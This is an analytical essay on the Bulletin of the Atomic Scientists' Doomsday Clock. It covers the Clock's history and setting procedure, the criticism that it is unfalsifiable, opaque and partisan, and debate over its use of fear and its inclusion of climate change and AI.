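# Criticism of the Doomsday Clock and of its inclusion of AI

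## What is the Doomsday Clock, and how did AI come to affect it?

The Doomsday Clock is a drawing of a clock face that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit publisher in Chicago, uses to show how close its experts think humanity is to a catastrophe of its own making. Midnight stands for that catastrophe. The Bulletin gave the time left before midnight in minutes until 2020 and has given it in seconds since. On 27 January 2026 it set the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever.

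The Bulletin calls the Clock "a metaphor" on its main Clock page, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The Clock has no mechanism and does not forecast a date. Each January a panel of experts decides whether to move the hands and explains its decision in the Clock statement. For sixty years the explanations dealt almost entirely with nuclear weapons. Climate change was added in 2007, and biological threats, cyberattacks and AI followed over the next decade.

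### The cover of June 1947

Scientists at the University of Chicago founded the Bulletin in 1945. They had helped build the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, the American weapons programme of the Second World War. The Bulletin's recent statements, such as *Closer than ever* (2025) and the Clock statement of January 2026, also list Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer as founders. The statements of 2014 to 2017, including the *2017 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2017), credit only the Chicago scientists.

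The publication began as a mimeographed newsletter. In June 1947 its editors turned it into a magazine, and co-founder Hyman Goldsmith asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the Manhattan Project, to design the cover. She chose a clock because a countdown conveys urgency and suggests that destruction will come unless somebody acts. At the time, the only danger the editors had in mind was atomic bombs falling on the world's capitals, according to National Geographic's *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75*.

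Langsdorf drew the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it seemed the right time on the page", according to the Bulletin's own history, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. A Bulletin FAQ republished by TRANSCEND Media Service quotes her as saying "it looked good to my eye." She therefore chose the original time for its appearance, and only the later moves express anyone's judgement of danger.

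The first of those moves came in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Eugene Rabinowitch, the magazine's editor and co-founder, consulted colleagues and moved the hand closer to midnight. But the Bulletin wrote in the accompanying text, "We do not advise Americans that doomsday is near," though it thought they had good reason for deep alarm. Rabinowitch later explained that he meant the Clock to reflect basic changes in the continuous danger of life in the nuclear age, and that it was "not a gauge to register the ups and downs" of international rivalry. The Bulletin's directors still quoted that explanation in *5 minutes to midnight* (2007), sixty years after the first cover.

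### How the Bulletin decides the setting

Rabinowitch made every decision himself until he died in 1973. He was a scientist who spoke fluent Russian, he talked constantly with experts inside and outside governments, and he explained his reasons in the magazine. After his death the Bulletin's board of directors took over. In 2008 a vote split that body into a Governing Board and a Science and Security Board, as the Bulletin recounts on its page about the *Science and Security Board*. The Science and Security Board has set the Clock ever since. (The Bulletin sometimes describes this board as having taken charge in 1973, which projects the present name back onto the old directors.)

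The Science and Security Board, which sets the Clock, is made up of specialists in nuclear, climate and technology questions. Its members also serve as the magazine's editorial advisers, suggest new contributors, and brief the Bulletin's management on man-made threats to human existence. Before deciding on a setting, they consult the Board of Sponsors, a separate group of distinguished scientists and other experts. The Bulletin advertises the Nobel laureates among the sponsors in each statement, and their number has fallen from 18 in 2007 to eight in 2026.

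The board starts its discussions in the autumn, and the announcement follows in the second half of January. The board left the hands where they were in 2016, 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024, but it still published a statement each time, usually warning that the lack of movement was not good news.

The Bulletin's board sets the Doomsday Clock by judgment and explains its decision in a written statement. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told The Walrus, in *The Doomsday Clock*, that the time does not come from feeding data into computers and reading off a number. In *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016), the board counted two achievements from the year before, the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme and the Paris climate accord. Against them it set worsening relations between the United States and Russia, the modernisation of nuclear arsenals, and national climate pledges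 too weak to meet the Paris goal. It found "no climate-related justification for a change", judged that the bad news at least cancelled the good, and left the clock unchanged. It attached no score or weight to any of these items.

### The settings

The Bulletin has moved the hands 27 times since 1947, 19 times forward and eight times back. The settings that matter most to the arguments about the Clock are these, with the main reasons that the Bulletin gave for them:

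| Year | Time to midnight | The Bulletin's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | None; the artist's choice |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet tests of hydrogen bombs |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | The superpowers avoid direct confrontation, and their scientists cooperate |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlaws nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The end of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
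| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea's nuclear test, the remaining American and Russian weapons, climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate dangers, made worse by information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mostly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| January 2026 | 85 seconds | Rivalry among the great powers and the collapse of international agreements |

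Langsdorf had drawn only the last part of the Clock's dial, and in 1991, after a vigorous debate, the directors chose a time outside it. Every move since 2010 has been toward midnight. In 2025 the board moved the hands by a single second, explaining that the world was already so close to catastrophe that even one second should count as a sign of extreme danger.

### Climate change joins nuclear weapons

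The Bulletin was publishing articles about the atmosphere long before the subject affected the Clock. In an essay for the Kroc Institute (2023), a centre for peace studies at the University of Notre Dame, Bronson traces the concern to contributors of the early 1960s. A 1978 cover story concluded that mankind was warming the Earth. The reasons for moving the hands were not purely nuclear in 1980, when the editors cited the deadlock over arms control, but also "crises of resources" and growing irrationality in the conduct of states.

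The formal change came in January 2007, when the directors moved the hands from seven minutes to midnight to five. They announced it at a joint news conference in Washington and London, according to the press release *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (2007). In their statement they called the dangers of climate change "nearly as dire" as those of nuclear weapons. They conceded that the effects might be less dramatic in the short term, but over three to four decades they expected warming to drastically harm the habitats on which human societies depend, and to contribute to mass migration and perhaps to wars over land and water.

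They also saw a practical link between the two dangers. Countries that wanted to cut carbon emissions were turning to nuclear power, and the plants that enrich uranium for reactors can be modified to enrich it for bombs.

Bronson describes the 2007 decision to include climate change as the answer to a long-standing question about whether the Clock measured how close humanity was to nuclear war or to self-destruction by any human-made technology. The choice was unnecessary in 1947, when only nuclear weapons could do such damage. By the early twenty-first century, she argues, nobody could seriously ask whether humanity was at greater risk than before without considering climate change. On this account, midnight came to mean any human-made global catastrophe rather than only nuclear war. Bronson acknowledges that the decision remains one of the Bulletin's most controversial, because a nuclear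 exchange could destroy civilisation in minutes while the climate changes over decades.

### Biological threats and disruptive technologies

In its own history, the Bulletin also dates the inclusion of "rapid developments in the life sciences and other emerging technologies" to 2007. But in its January 2007 statement, it made a case only for including nuclear weapons and climate change. The newer dangers got their own passages in later years.

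*Five Minutes Is Too Close* (2014) gave emerging technologies a full section. The board worried less about any one invention than about how fast all of them were advancing. It pointed out that computing power had grown a billionfold between 1965 and 2008, and asked what happens when scientists create something with good intentions that society then cannot control. Bioengineering might eradicate diseases but could also give terrorists infectious weapons. Armies might program robots to hunt people, though robots could also help after a disaster. The board asked the United Nations for new rules and institutions to manage such technologies, which are known as "dual-use".

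A year later, in *Three Minutes and Counting*, board members Eden, Rosner and colleagues (2015) used the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as their example. They observed that doctors had known well enough how to stop it, but political institutions had responded slowly and sometimes not at all. They concluded that governments needed faster ways to deal with new diseases and bioterrorism. They also warned that cyberattacks could destabilise governments and financial institutions.

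The Bulletin now groups most of the newer dangers under "disruptive technologies", which it lists alongside nuclear risk and climate change when describing the board's work. In 2020 the board still named only two existential dangers, nuclear war and climate change. It described information warfare, the deliberate spread of falsehood by digital means, as a "threat multiplier" that makes the other dangers worse by weakening society's ability to respond to them.

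### AI in the Clock statements

The board listed "killer robots" among the emerging dangers in 2014, but neither that statement nor the 2007 one uses the words "artificial intelligence". The January 2015 statement does, perhaps for the first time in a Clock statement, although one from between 2010 and 2013 may have used them earlier. Eden and colleagues gave AI a single sentence, reporting that advances in the field had led "a number of prominent individuals" to worry about human command and control in the coming decades. This could refer to weapons or to AI in general, and the board was passing on other people's concern without adding its own judgement.

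In 2016, the Bulletin's board wrote that AI, "particularly for use in robotic weapons", had the potential to create risk on a global scale, as did biotechnology and cyber technology. For all three, it asked governments to strengthen the institutions that regulate new technologies and to create bodies that would look into potentially catastrophic misuses. The board was concerned about people doing harm with AI, and it did not discuss AI systems that might escape their makers' control.

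The 2019 statement again grouped AI with synthetic biology and cyberwarfare, and the Bulletin (2019) called for new global governance structures to manage such fast-moving technologies.

In *A moment of historic danger* (2024), published that January, the board named generative AI, which produces text and images, as the previous year's most significant development in disruptive technology. It noted that programs such as GPT-4 had led some respected experts to fear for human existence, but called this "highly contested" because other experts found the fear speculative and a distraction from harms already under way. The clock stayed at 90 seconds to midnight that year.

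In 2025 the Bulletin's board listed the growing use of AI on the battlefield and in social media among its newer concerns. In 2026 it asked for international guidelines on the use of AI. *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (UChicago News, 2026) lists AI and disinformation among the major threats that the board thought had worsened.

No one can work out how many of the four seconds lost in January 2026 were due to AI, because the board judges everything together. AI does not seem to have been the main cause of any move so far. In the Bulletin's short summaries of the 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026 moves, the main reasons are nuclear danger, climate change, the war in Ukraine and the failures of political leaders, and AI is not named.

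The clock was still set at 85 seconds to midnight in early December 2026, and the Bulletin appears not to have changed its procedure since the last announcement. The next announcement is due in January 2027, according to Talker News's *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

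## Does the Clock measure danger or record its setters' opinions?

Critics of the Clock argue that nobody could ever find out whether a setting was right, because "85 seconds to midnight" comes with no probability and no deadline. After more than seventy years of settings, the British journalist James Ball (2023) asked in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, "Do we just wait for them to be correct?" If fifty years pass without a nuclear war, the board can say that the danger was real and that leaders listened or got lucky. If a war starts next month, the board can point to its warnings. A Clock setting is therefore unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could show it to be wrong.

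Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from 2005 to 2015, replied in *The Doomsday Clockwork* (2017) to readers who wondered why humanity was still here after 70 years of the Clock. She wrote that national leaders "have so far heeded warnings", opened lines of communication with their adversaries and negotiated treaties. She may well be right, but her explanation makes survival evidence for the Clock, and presumably a disaster would be evidence for it too.

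### Forecasts that can fail

Weather forecasters accept a harder test. They state a probability for an event that will or will not happen by a certain date, and afterwards anyone can work out how far off they were. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a calm analyst gives a 20% probability that some country will test a nuclear weapon by the end of next year, and a worried analyst gives 70%. If no country does, the calm analyst scores 0.2² = 0.04 and the worried one 0.7² = 0.49. If a test does take place, the calm analyst scores 0.64 and the worried one 0.09. A single question proves little, because unlikely things sometimes happen to good forecasters. Over a hundred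 questions, though, the averages start to separate people who know something from people who don't. (Anyone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.)

Nobody can do this calculation for a Clock setting, because a setting includes no probability to put into the formula and no date for checking the outcome.

Switching from seconds to percentages would be of limited help, at least for human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. Every score on record must therefore come from a period that humanity survived, and in such a period the lowest forecast always scores best. The difference is tiny after one safe year, when a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. Long survival is only slightly more informative. Humanity's chance of surviving from 1947 to 2026 was about 45% if the risk was a constant 1% a year, and about 92% if it was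 0.1%. Those 79 years of survival therefore favour the lower estimate by roughly two to one, which is weak evidence for choosing between estimates that differ tenfold.

The Bulletin's midnight includes catastrophes short of extinction, and a nuclear war might leave survivors who could check the forecasts. But nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from. They can build a record by answering smaller questions, such as whether a country will test a weapon or a treaty will lapse. A good record would make a forecaster's estimate of the larger risk slightly more credible, but it wouldn't test that estimate directly.

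Some critics overlook this difficulty themselves. In January 2024 an article in UnHerd, a British online magazine, argued that events had refuted two of the Clock's moves. In 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, the Bulletin moved the hands from 14 minutes to midnight to nine. The article argued that this call "looks off" because India has since handled its arsenal responsibly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the Bulletin moved the hands two minutes closer, partly for fear of nuclear terrorism, and no such attack came. But a risk can be real without materialising, and if no observation can count against a setting, the events of the last twenty-five years cannot count against these two.

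Benedict answered these criticisms by writing that the Clock is "not a forecasting tool" and that the board studies past events and present trends but does not predict the future. Tom Vaughan objected in Scientific American's *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (2018) that a clock face running towards midnight implies a prediction, whatever its owners say. The board's own wording is better evidence that it makes predictions. In 2017 the Bulletin repeated a sentence from its two previous announcements: "The probability of global catastrophe is very high." That sentence is a forecast, although it lacks the number and date that would let anyone check it.

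### The method that the board keeps to itself

Outsiders who cannot check the result might still be able to check the reasoning. Ball asked where they could find a formal methodology and whether anyone had peer-reviewed it. Alex Barasch had similarly complained in Slate in 2018 that the Bulletin neither explained its method nor tried to quantify it.

In January 2016, a blogger writing *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* for Scientific American asked the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, how the board decides where to set the Clock. Mecklin replied, "We don't reveal the exact specifics." He would say only that the setting was "not a numerical answer" from an equation, but the best judgement of experts who know the subject in detail. The blogger concluded that the Clock measures how worried the board's members are. Mecklin said he understood why people wanted to turn it into a metric, and the blogger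 countered that the way the Bulletin presents the Clock practically guarantees that they will.

In January 2018, the physicist Lawrence Krauss told The New Republic, for its article *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*, that the experts discuss each danger at length and converge on a number that is "frankly arbitrary". At the time, Krauss chaired the Board of Sponsors, which the Science and Security Board consults.

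The Bulletin itself published one of the better tests of its openness. Vaidyanathan (2022), *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight*, described how members of Stanford's undergraduate ethics team each spent several hours in its archives trying to work out how the board sets the Clock. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's head, had advised one critic to familiarise himself with its "painstaking and serious process", but the students were unable to do so. They accepted that the board had thought carefully about the state of the world, but could not tell how many seconds the Trump administration had added or the Biden administration had removed. Their captain, Sarah Yribarren, suspected that the board "figured out what the general vibe was and put a number for the vibe". She wanted a codebook showing how events translate into seconds. When asked for her own setting, she laughed and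 suggested four minutes, and nothing the Bulletin has published would show her to be wrong.

Benedict compares the board to a doctor making a diagnosis. It looks at measurements, such as the number of nuclear weapons and the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, as a doctor looks at lab tests. It also weighs things that are harder to measure, such as whether governments keep their agreements, as a doctor does when talking with the patient's family. This is a reasonable defence of expert judgement, since a diagnosis can be useful without coming from an equation. But doctors earn trust in ways that the board can't. They have seen many patients with the same disease and learned how those patients fared, while the board has only one world to study, and the catastrophe it warns of hasn't yet happened. A doctor's colleague can also examine the same patient and disagree for stated reasons.

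Krauss also suggested ignoring the number and watching which way it moves. People can argue much more usefully about whether the world is getting more or less dangerous than about whether two minutes is correct. This seems to me the most defensible reading of the Clock, but the Bulletin does not stick to it. Krauss himself, in the same interview, called it significant that the hands were as close to midnight as they had ever been. He also expected the steps to shrink as the hands neared midnight, because people want some "real estate" left on the dial, which means the size of a step depends partly on how much room remains.

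### Why the hands stood still in 1962

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker compared the Clock's settings in different years. It stood at seven minutes to midnight in 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but at five in 2007, a far calmer year. Pinker took this as a sign that the Bulletin does not base its settings on any objective indicator of security. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* made a similar comparison in 2015, when the board chose three minutes. The Clock had last shown that time in the mid-1980s, when the world had roughly 60,000 nuclear weapons.

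The 1962 puzzle is partly explained by the addition of climate change in 2007, which meant that year's setting covered more than the earlier one. But the Bulletin can rely on this explanation only so far, because it also compares the Clock across decades. It announces records, and in 2020 it declared the international security situation more dangerous than it had ever been, "even at the height of the Cold War".

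A fuller reply is Eugene Rabinowitch's old principle that the Clock reflects lasting danger, not passing rivalry. Raymond Pierrehumbert, a climate physicist on the board, makes much the same point in *Is It Time to Call Time on the Doomsday Clock?* He says the Clock shows an underlying state of risk that may take decades to play out, not the danger of nuclear war this year. On this view, the Cuban missile crisis was a temporary rise in danger, and the arsenals and hostility behind it existed before and after.

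Benedict's explanation is more practical. She wrote that the crisis lasted ten days and that too little was known at the time about the standoff or how it would end. Afterwards the two governments set up a direct telephone line and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and the Bulletin moved the hands back. Both explanations fit the events of 1962. The crisis may even have reduced the lasting danger, if it frightened leaders into safer arrangements.

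Recent moves are harder to reconcile with Rabinowitch's view. The board attributed the 2023 setting largely to the war in Ukraine. In 2026 the Bulletin highlighted three conflicts from the previous year: the continuing war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran. The fighting between India and Pakistan ended after 88 hours, more than eight months before the announcement. It is odd to list less than four days of fighting among the reasons for moving the hands if ten days on the brink of war over Cuba were too brief to move them.

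The board does connect these events to slower changes. In 2023 it argued that the war in Ukraine was eroding norms of conduct that the response to other dangers depends on, and in 2026 it also cited China's growing arsenal and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. These are the kind of changes Rabinowitch had in mind. Still, the board can interpret almost any war as evidence of a deeper trend. It probably does so more readily because it must publish a new explanation every January and looks for one in the events of the past year.

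### The charge of partisanship

Because the reasoning is private and the result can't be checked, readers have to trust the people who set the Clock, and conservative critics don't. *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020), published by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank in Washington, attributes the Clock's advance to an "overwhelmingly liberal interpretation of world events". It objects that the Bulletin blamed Iran's renewed enrichment of uranium on Donald Trump's withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement, although the agreement's limits were due to expire anyway. It also criticizes the Bulletin's treatment of North Korea. In 2020 the Bulletin listed Trump's failure to reach a deal with North Korea among its reasons for alarm, even though the country had not tested a nuclear weapon for more than two years. The hands did not move in 2016, when Barack Obama was president and North Korea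 tested two nuclear weapons.

The North Korean example is weaker than it looks. The board had already announced the 2016 setting when the second test took place that September, and at its next decision, in January 2017, it moved the hands forward. It had also moved them forward twice under Obama, in 2012 and 2015. The January 2017 move is actually a better example for the critics. Trump had been president for six days, and the board's reasons included his comments on nuclear weapons and his administration's doubts about climate science. It was judging him largely on words. (The board said that it had moved the hands only half a minute because he had been in office for a matter of days.)

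Anne Hendershott, a sociologist, repeated the charge with recent examples in The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026). She argued that the strikes on Iran had set its nuclear programme back by up to two years, so a neutral board would have moved the hands away from midnight. She also objected to the board treating Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, as a source of danger. The board thought that nobody knew how much damage the strikes had done or where more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had gone, and that Iran might now pursue a bomb in secret. These positions are partly compatible, because the strikes could have delayed the programme by two years and also made Iran more determined to finish it. The disagreement over Golden Dome is deeper, because Hendershott thinks a missile shield protects people and the board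 thinks it will prompt Russia and China to build more missiles.

Benedict's general answer is that working for humanity's survival "is not a political agenda". Hardly anyone disputes that aim, but people disagree about which policies serve it, and the Bulletin takes sides. Benedict, for example, advised readers to tell their representatives that they didn't want more tax money spent on nuclear weapons or fossil fuel subsidies, which is political advice even if it is good.

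Critics could cite more of the 2026 statement than they have. In the main text, the Bulletin asks Congress to "repudiate President Trump's war on renewable energy". The section on disruptive technologies is angrier. There the Bulletin complains of a president who "personally participates in distributing fake information", citing AI-generated videos about a miracle medical bed, and of "ignorance-driven, meat-ax budget cuts" to research. However, in the main text it also accuses Russia and China, along with the United States, of growing aggression, and it credits Trump with "a glimmer of hope" for his early efforts to halt the war in Ukraine.

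The complaint about the videos has some connection to the Clock, since the board argues that false information makes it harder for societies to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. But a video about a medical bed is far from a global catastrophe. The passage on research cuts is stranger, because the board complains that the government is damaging "the scientific base out of which disruptive technologies emerge" in a section that treats those technologies as threats. The cuts may be foolish, and the board argues more convincingly elsewhere that losing public health expertise leaves the country less able to handle a pandemic. But it doesn't explain why less research in general would bring catastrophe closer. The board seems to be defending science as an institution, which is understandable for a group of scientists but isn't the Clock's purpose.

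### Counting the moves by party

Benedict also wrote that the Bulletin had moved the hands away from midnight almost as often as toward it, and as often under Republican presidents as under Democratic ones. The claim already appears in the 2015 version of her answers, which TRANSCEND Media Service republished. By then the hands had moved away from midnight eight times and toward it 13 times, so "almost as often" was generous. The comparison between the parties was fair if she meant moves in either direction, since there had been 11 under Republicans and ten under Democrats.

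Here is the count up to January 2026, with each move listed under the president in office at the time:

| Period and party of the president | Toward midnight | Away from midnight |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1991, Republican | 3 | 6 |
| 1947 to 1991, Democratic | 4 | 1 |
| 1992 to January 2026, Republican | 7 | 0 |
| 1992 to January 2026, Democratic | 5 | 1 |

Six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republican presidents, which would be unlikely if the board simply disliked the party. But all six came in 1991 or earlier, under Eisenhower, Nixon, Reagan and George H. W. Bush, when different people set the Clock. These moves are therefore little evidence of whether the Bulletin's politics have shifted since.

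The later moves don't settle the matter either. Since 1991 the hands have advanced by a net ten minutes and ten seconds under Democrats, and by five minutes and 25 seconds under Republicans. That comparison is too favorable to the board, because the early steps were large and the recent ones tiny. Proportionally, the time left shrank by almost the same factor under each party, about 3.5 under Democrats and 3.4 under Republicans. Republicans held the presidency for only about 14 of those years, compared with 20 for Democrats, so the pace was somewhat faster under Republicans. I wouldn't read much into the difference, because there were only 13 moves and some were prompted by events that no American president chose, such as India's tests.

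A preference for arms control explains the Clock's moves better than a preference for a party. The Bulletin cited agreements between governments among its reasons for six of the eight moves away from midnight, whoever signed them. Keith Payne, a specialist in nuclear strategy, objected in National Review in 2010, days after the board had moved the hands back under Obama, that the Clock gave too much weight to nuclear testing and formal arms control. This preference worked in favour of Republican presidents in the 1970s and 1980s. It now counts against them because Republican presidents have since taken the United States out of the treaty limiting missile defences, the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and the agreement with Iran.

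## Does the Clock work as a warning, and does adding more threats weaken it?

The Bulletin's usual answer to complaints about its method is that the Clock exists to get people's attention. In a conversation with Mecklin (2025), *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, Kennette Benedict recalled that in 2005 she did not at first want the job of running the Bulletin. She changed her mind after talking to communications staff at the MacArthur Foundation, the charity where she worked, who "drooled over the Doomsday Clock" and thought that anyone connected with it could reach a broad public.

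According to a 2015 University of Chicago profile of Benedict, the board had mostly moved the hands quietly in earlier years, and the press had made little of it. She turned the announcement into an event. CNN broadcast the 2007 announcement live, and more than 2,000 media outlets covered the one in 2015. Mecklin says the Bulletin's website now has about 600,000 readers a month, 15 or 20 times as many as when he arrived, though the growth has other causes too, such as the move from print to digital publishing. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), Alexandra Bell, who now runs the Bulletin, asked whether a plain statement from a group of scientists would have the same global reach. It almost certainly would not, since few symbols even get this much free publicity.

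Bell also calls the Clock "a call to action", but there is much less evidence that it works as one. Benedict, who teaches at a university, told Mecklin that when she asks young people how many nuclear weapons exist and what harm they could do, "you just draw a blank still". She attributes this partly to state secrecy, but the Clock has evidently become famous without teaching its audience much about the weapons that inspired it. Some people do act in response to it. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *89 seconds to midnight* (2025) reported that Ira Helfand and others in Massachusetts who were already campaigning against nuclear weapons took that year's announcement as a reason to recruit more people.

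International relations scholar Juha Vuori analysed the Clock in the journal Security Dialogue in 2010 as a series of attempts at "securitisation", which means persuading an audience that something threatens its survival and justifies exceptional measures. An attempt succeeds only if the audience is persuaded, and press coverage cannot show whether it was.

### "Scaring men into rationality"

Eugene Rabinowitch said that the Bulletin's purpose was "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality". Steven Pinker quotes the phrase against the Clock in *Enlightenment Now* and argues that frightening people about catastrophes itself does harm. American fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union helped drive the nuclear arms race. Pinker also thinks that people who believe humanity is doomed have little reason to make sacrifices for its future. He sees warnings like the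 Clock as part of a wider historical pessimism that overlooks how much human life has improved.

Michael Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, made the charge of fatalism at more length in *The Trouble with Doomsday* (2017). He granted that talk of doomsday may scare some people into activism, but thought others would see no point in looking for solutions if the end is near. He added that such talk makes gradual measures look worthless, because a modest treaty or a new safety rule always seems too small compared with the end of the world.

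He also retold a story about an American professor who asked her students to design their own Doomsday Clocks. Many of them resented the physicists for starting in the last 15 minutes before midnight. They set their clocks to nine, ten or eleven o'clock because they had more faith in people's ability to overcome difficulties. Ball made a similar complaint, comparing the dial to a risk scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. He exaggerated only slightly, since the Clock's safest setting ever, 17 minutes to midnight, left just 2.4% of the time on a twelve-hour face.

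Tom Vaughan (2020) criticised the Clock as fatalistic without sharing Pinker's optimism. In *Apocalypse Is Not Inevitable*, he called the news on climate change dire and doubted that history tends towards progress, but he objected to the Clock because he thought its message was that the end is near and people can do very little about it.

The philosopher Émile Torres defended the use of fear in a 2023 Salon article, *The Doomsday Clock is an imperfect metaphor*. Torres accepts that the Clock is meant to scare people and argues that they have good reason to be scared. Soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide, and Torres cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill five billion people, most of them by starvation. For Torres, the fear should be the kind that, in the words of the philosopher Günther Anders, drives people "into the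 streets instead of under cover".

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary, but it doesn't address Rühle's question about what frightened people do next. Torres admits that it is hard to know whether the Clock produces the right kind of fear. The Clock has not inspired large protests, but some political leaders take it seriously. The Kremlin reacted to the 2023 announcement with alarm, although it blamed the United States and NATO.

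### What the research can tell us about fear

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests whether seeing the Clock changes what people believe or do. Research on nuclear weapons and public opinion is patchy overall. For *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) screened 18,505 results from two large databases and kept 256 articles published between 1987 and January 2024. Only 57 of the articles used samples that represented the general population, and ten used validated scales to measure what people did, such as signing petitions or donating. Of the researchers, 84% had published just one article on the subject.

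The Bulletin published one public health study that uses the Clock. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, announced in 2025 that two of its researchers, Samuel Justin Sinclair and David Silbersweig, had compared the Clock's settings with American death rates. When the hands were closer to midnight, death rates were higher for suicide, accidents, Alzheimer's disease, and alcohol and drug use, and lower for cancer, HIV and diabetes. This is not evidence that the Clock harms or helps anyone, because the hands have moved almost entirely toward midnight since 1991, and any death rate that rose or fell steadily over those decades will correlate with them.

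Health researchers have studied frightening messages for decades and still disagree about whether they are effective. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021), one camp says that such messages make people defensive and rarely work, while the other says that they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Even if the second camp is right, its findings may not apply to the Clock. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung can stop smoking, but a person who reads that it is 85 seconds to midnight has no comparable next step. Most people see the number in news reports, which seldom suggest anything to do.

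Climate researchers have come closer to testing the Clock's style of warning. In a trial published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tried eleven approaches on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. One, as the website Resilience explains, presented the effects of climate change in a doom-laden way. It increased people's willingness to share climate information by about 12%, more than any other approach. But none of the eleven persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. If the Clock works in the same way, it would attract publicity but lead to little action.

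Midnight also implies a threshold after which it is too late. *Tipping points ahead?* (2022) compared descriptions of climate change as a steady process with ones that warned of sudden shifts. The results did not support common claims about how such warnings affect people's sense of risk and their motivation. The warnings in the study were fairly mild, though, and the pandemic may have affected the answers.

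Some evidence suggests that fear of war discourages people from planning ahead. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money, even after the researchers allowed for many economic, demographic and psychological differences. This fits the charge of fatalism, but people who don't save may still vote or march.

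Warnings can change opinions when they come with an explanation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from AI, if companies develop it unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and the people who had known least about the subject changed their views most. The survey measured views, not actions, and its respondents had chosen to spend an evening on the question, whereas most people encounter the Clock as a headline.

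### Several threats on one dial

Some members of the Bulletin's board resisted when Benedict proposed adding climate change to the Clock, because they feared it would dilute the Bulletin's mission. The Chicago Tribune thought so too. Benedict told Mecklin that she has "no regrets about it". Critics still make the complaint, but they mean several different things by it.

Some critics argue that the newer threats are not severe enough to belong on the Clock. Tristin Hopper argued in Canada's National Post in 2018 that climate change, though worrying, is not comparable to nuclear war. Rühle doubted that cyberattacks were comparable either, and he thought that combining such a "smorgasbord" of threats had muddled the message. Torres, who defends the Clock, concedes that climate change is unlikely to wipe out humanity. But midnight covers more than extinction, so a threat does not have to be as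 bad as nuclear war to be included. The objection is stronger against cyberattacks than against climate change.

A better objection is that combining the threats loses information. *The Death of the Doomsday Clock* (2026), a post on the American politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, says that the old Clock made "a certain kind of sense" as experts' opinion of the chance of nuclear war. The author cannot see how anyone could combine nuclear weapons, AI, disease and climate change into one measure. In 2016 the board welcomed the nuclear agreement with Iran but left the hands unchanged, so anyone who looked only at the Clock would not have known that it approved. The Clock once gave governments visible credit for signing a treaty, but it can't reliably do that if bad climate news cancels the credit.

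Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford who studied existential risks, was more concerned about the Clock's effect on its audience. "You can't live your life at 3 minutes to midnight," he told Live Science in 2016. He warned that a "grab bag of threats" can paralyse people, who do better with smaller tasks such as making accidental nuclear explosions less likely. Pinker similarly argues that people can worry about only so much. Both ideas are plausible, but neither man tested his on the Clock.

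The threats can also call for conflicting remedies. Will Boisvert made this argument in *Fear and Time*, a 2015 essay for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours technological solutions to environmental problems. His main example was nuclear power, which can slow climate change by replacing coal, but which the Bulletin's contributors often described as a potential catastrophe. A government has to compare the danger of more reactors with the danger of more warming. Boisvert argued that doomsday talk makes this comparison impossible because it treats every risk as if it were infinite. He was too hard on the Clock, since no symbol could settle energy policy, but he was right that a single hand can't show that reducing one threat may increase another.

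### Does climate change have a midnight?

*Is It Time to Call Time on the Doomsday Clock?*, an essay published by Wired in January 2023, argues that a ticking clock suits a war that could start tonight, whereas each extra kilogram of carbon dioxide adds to a disaster at some undefined point in the future. Treating the two together, it says, "blurs the meaning of one of our most powerful symbols".

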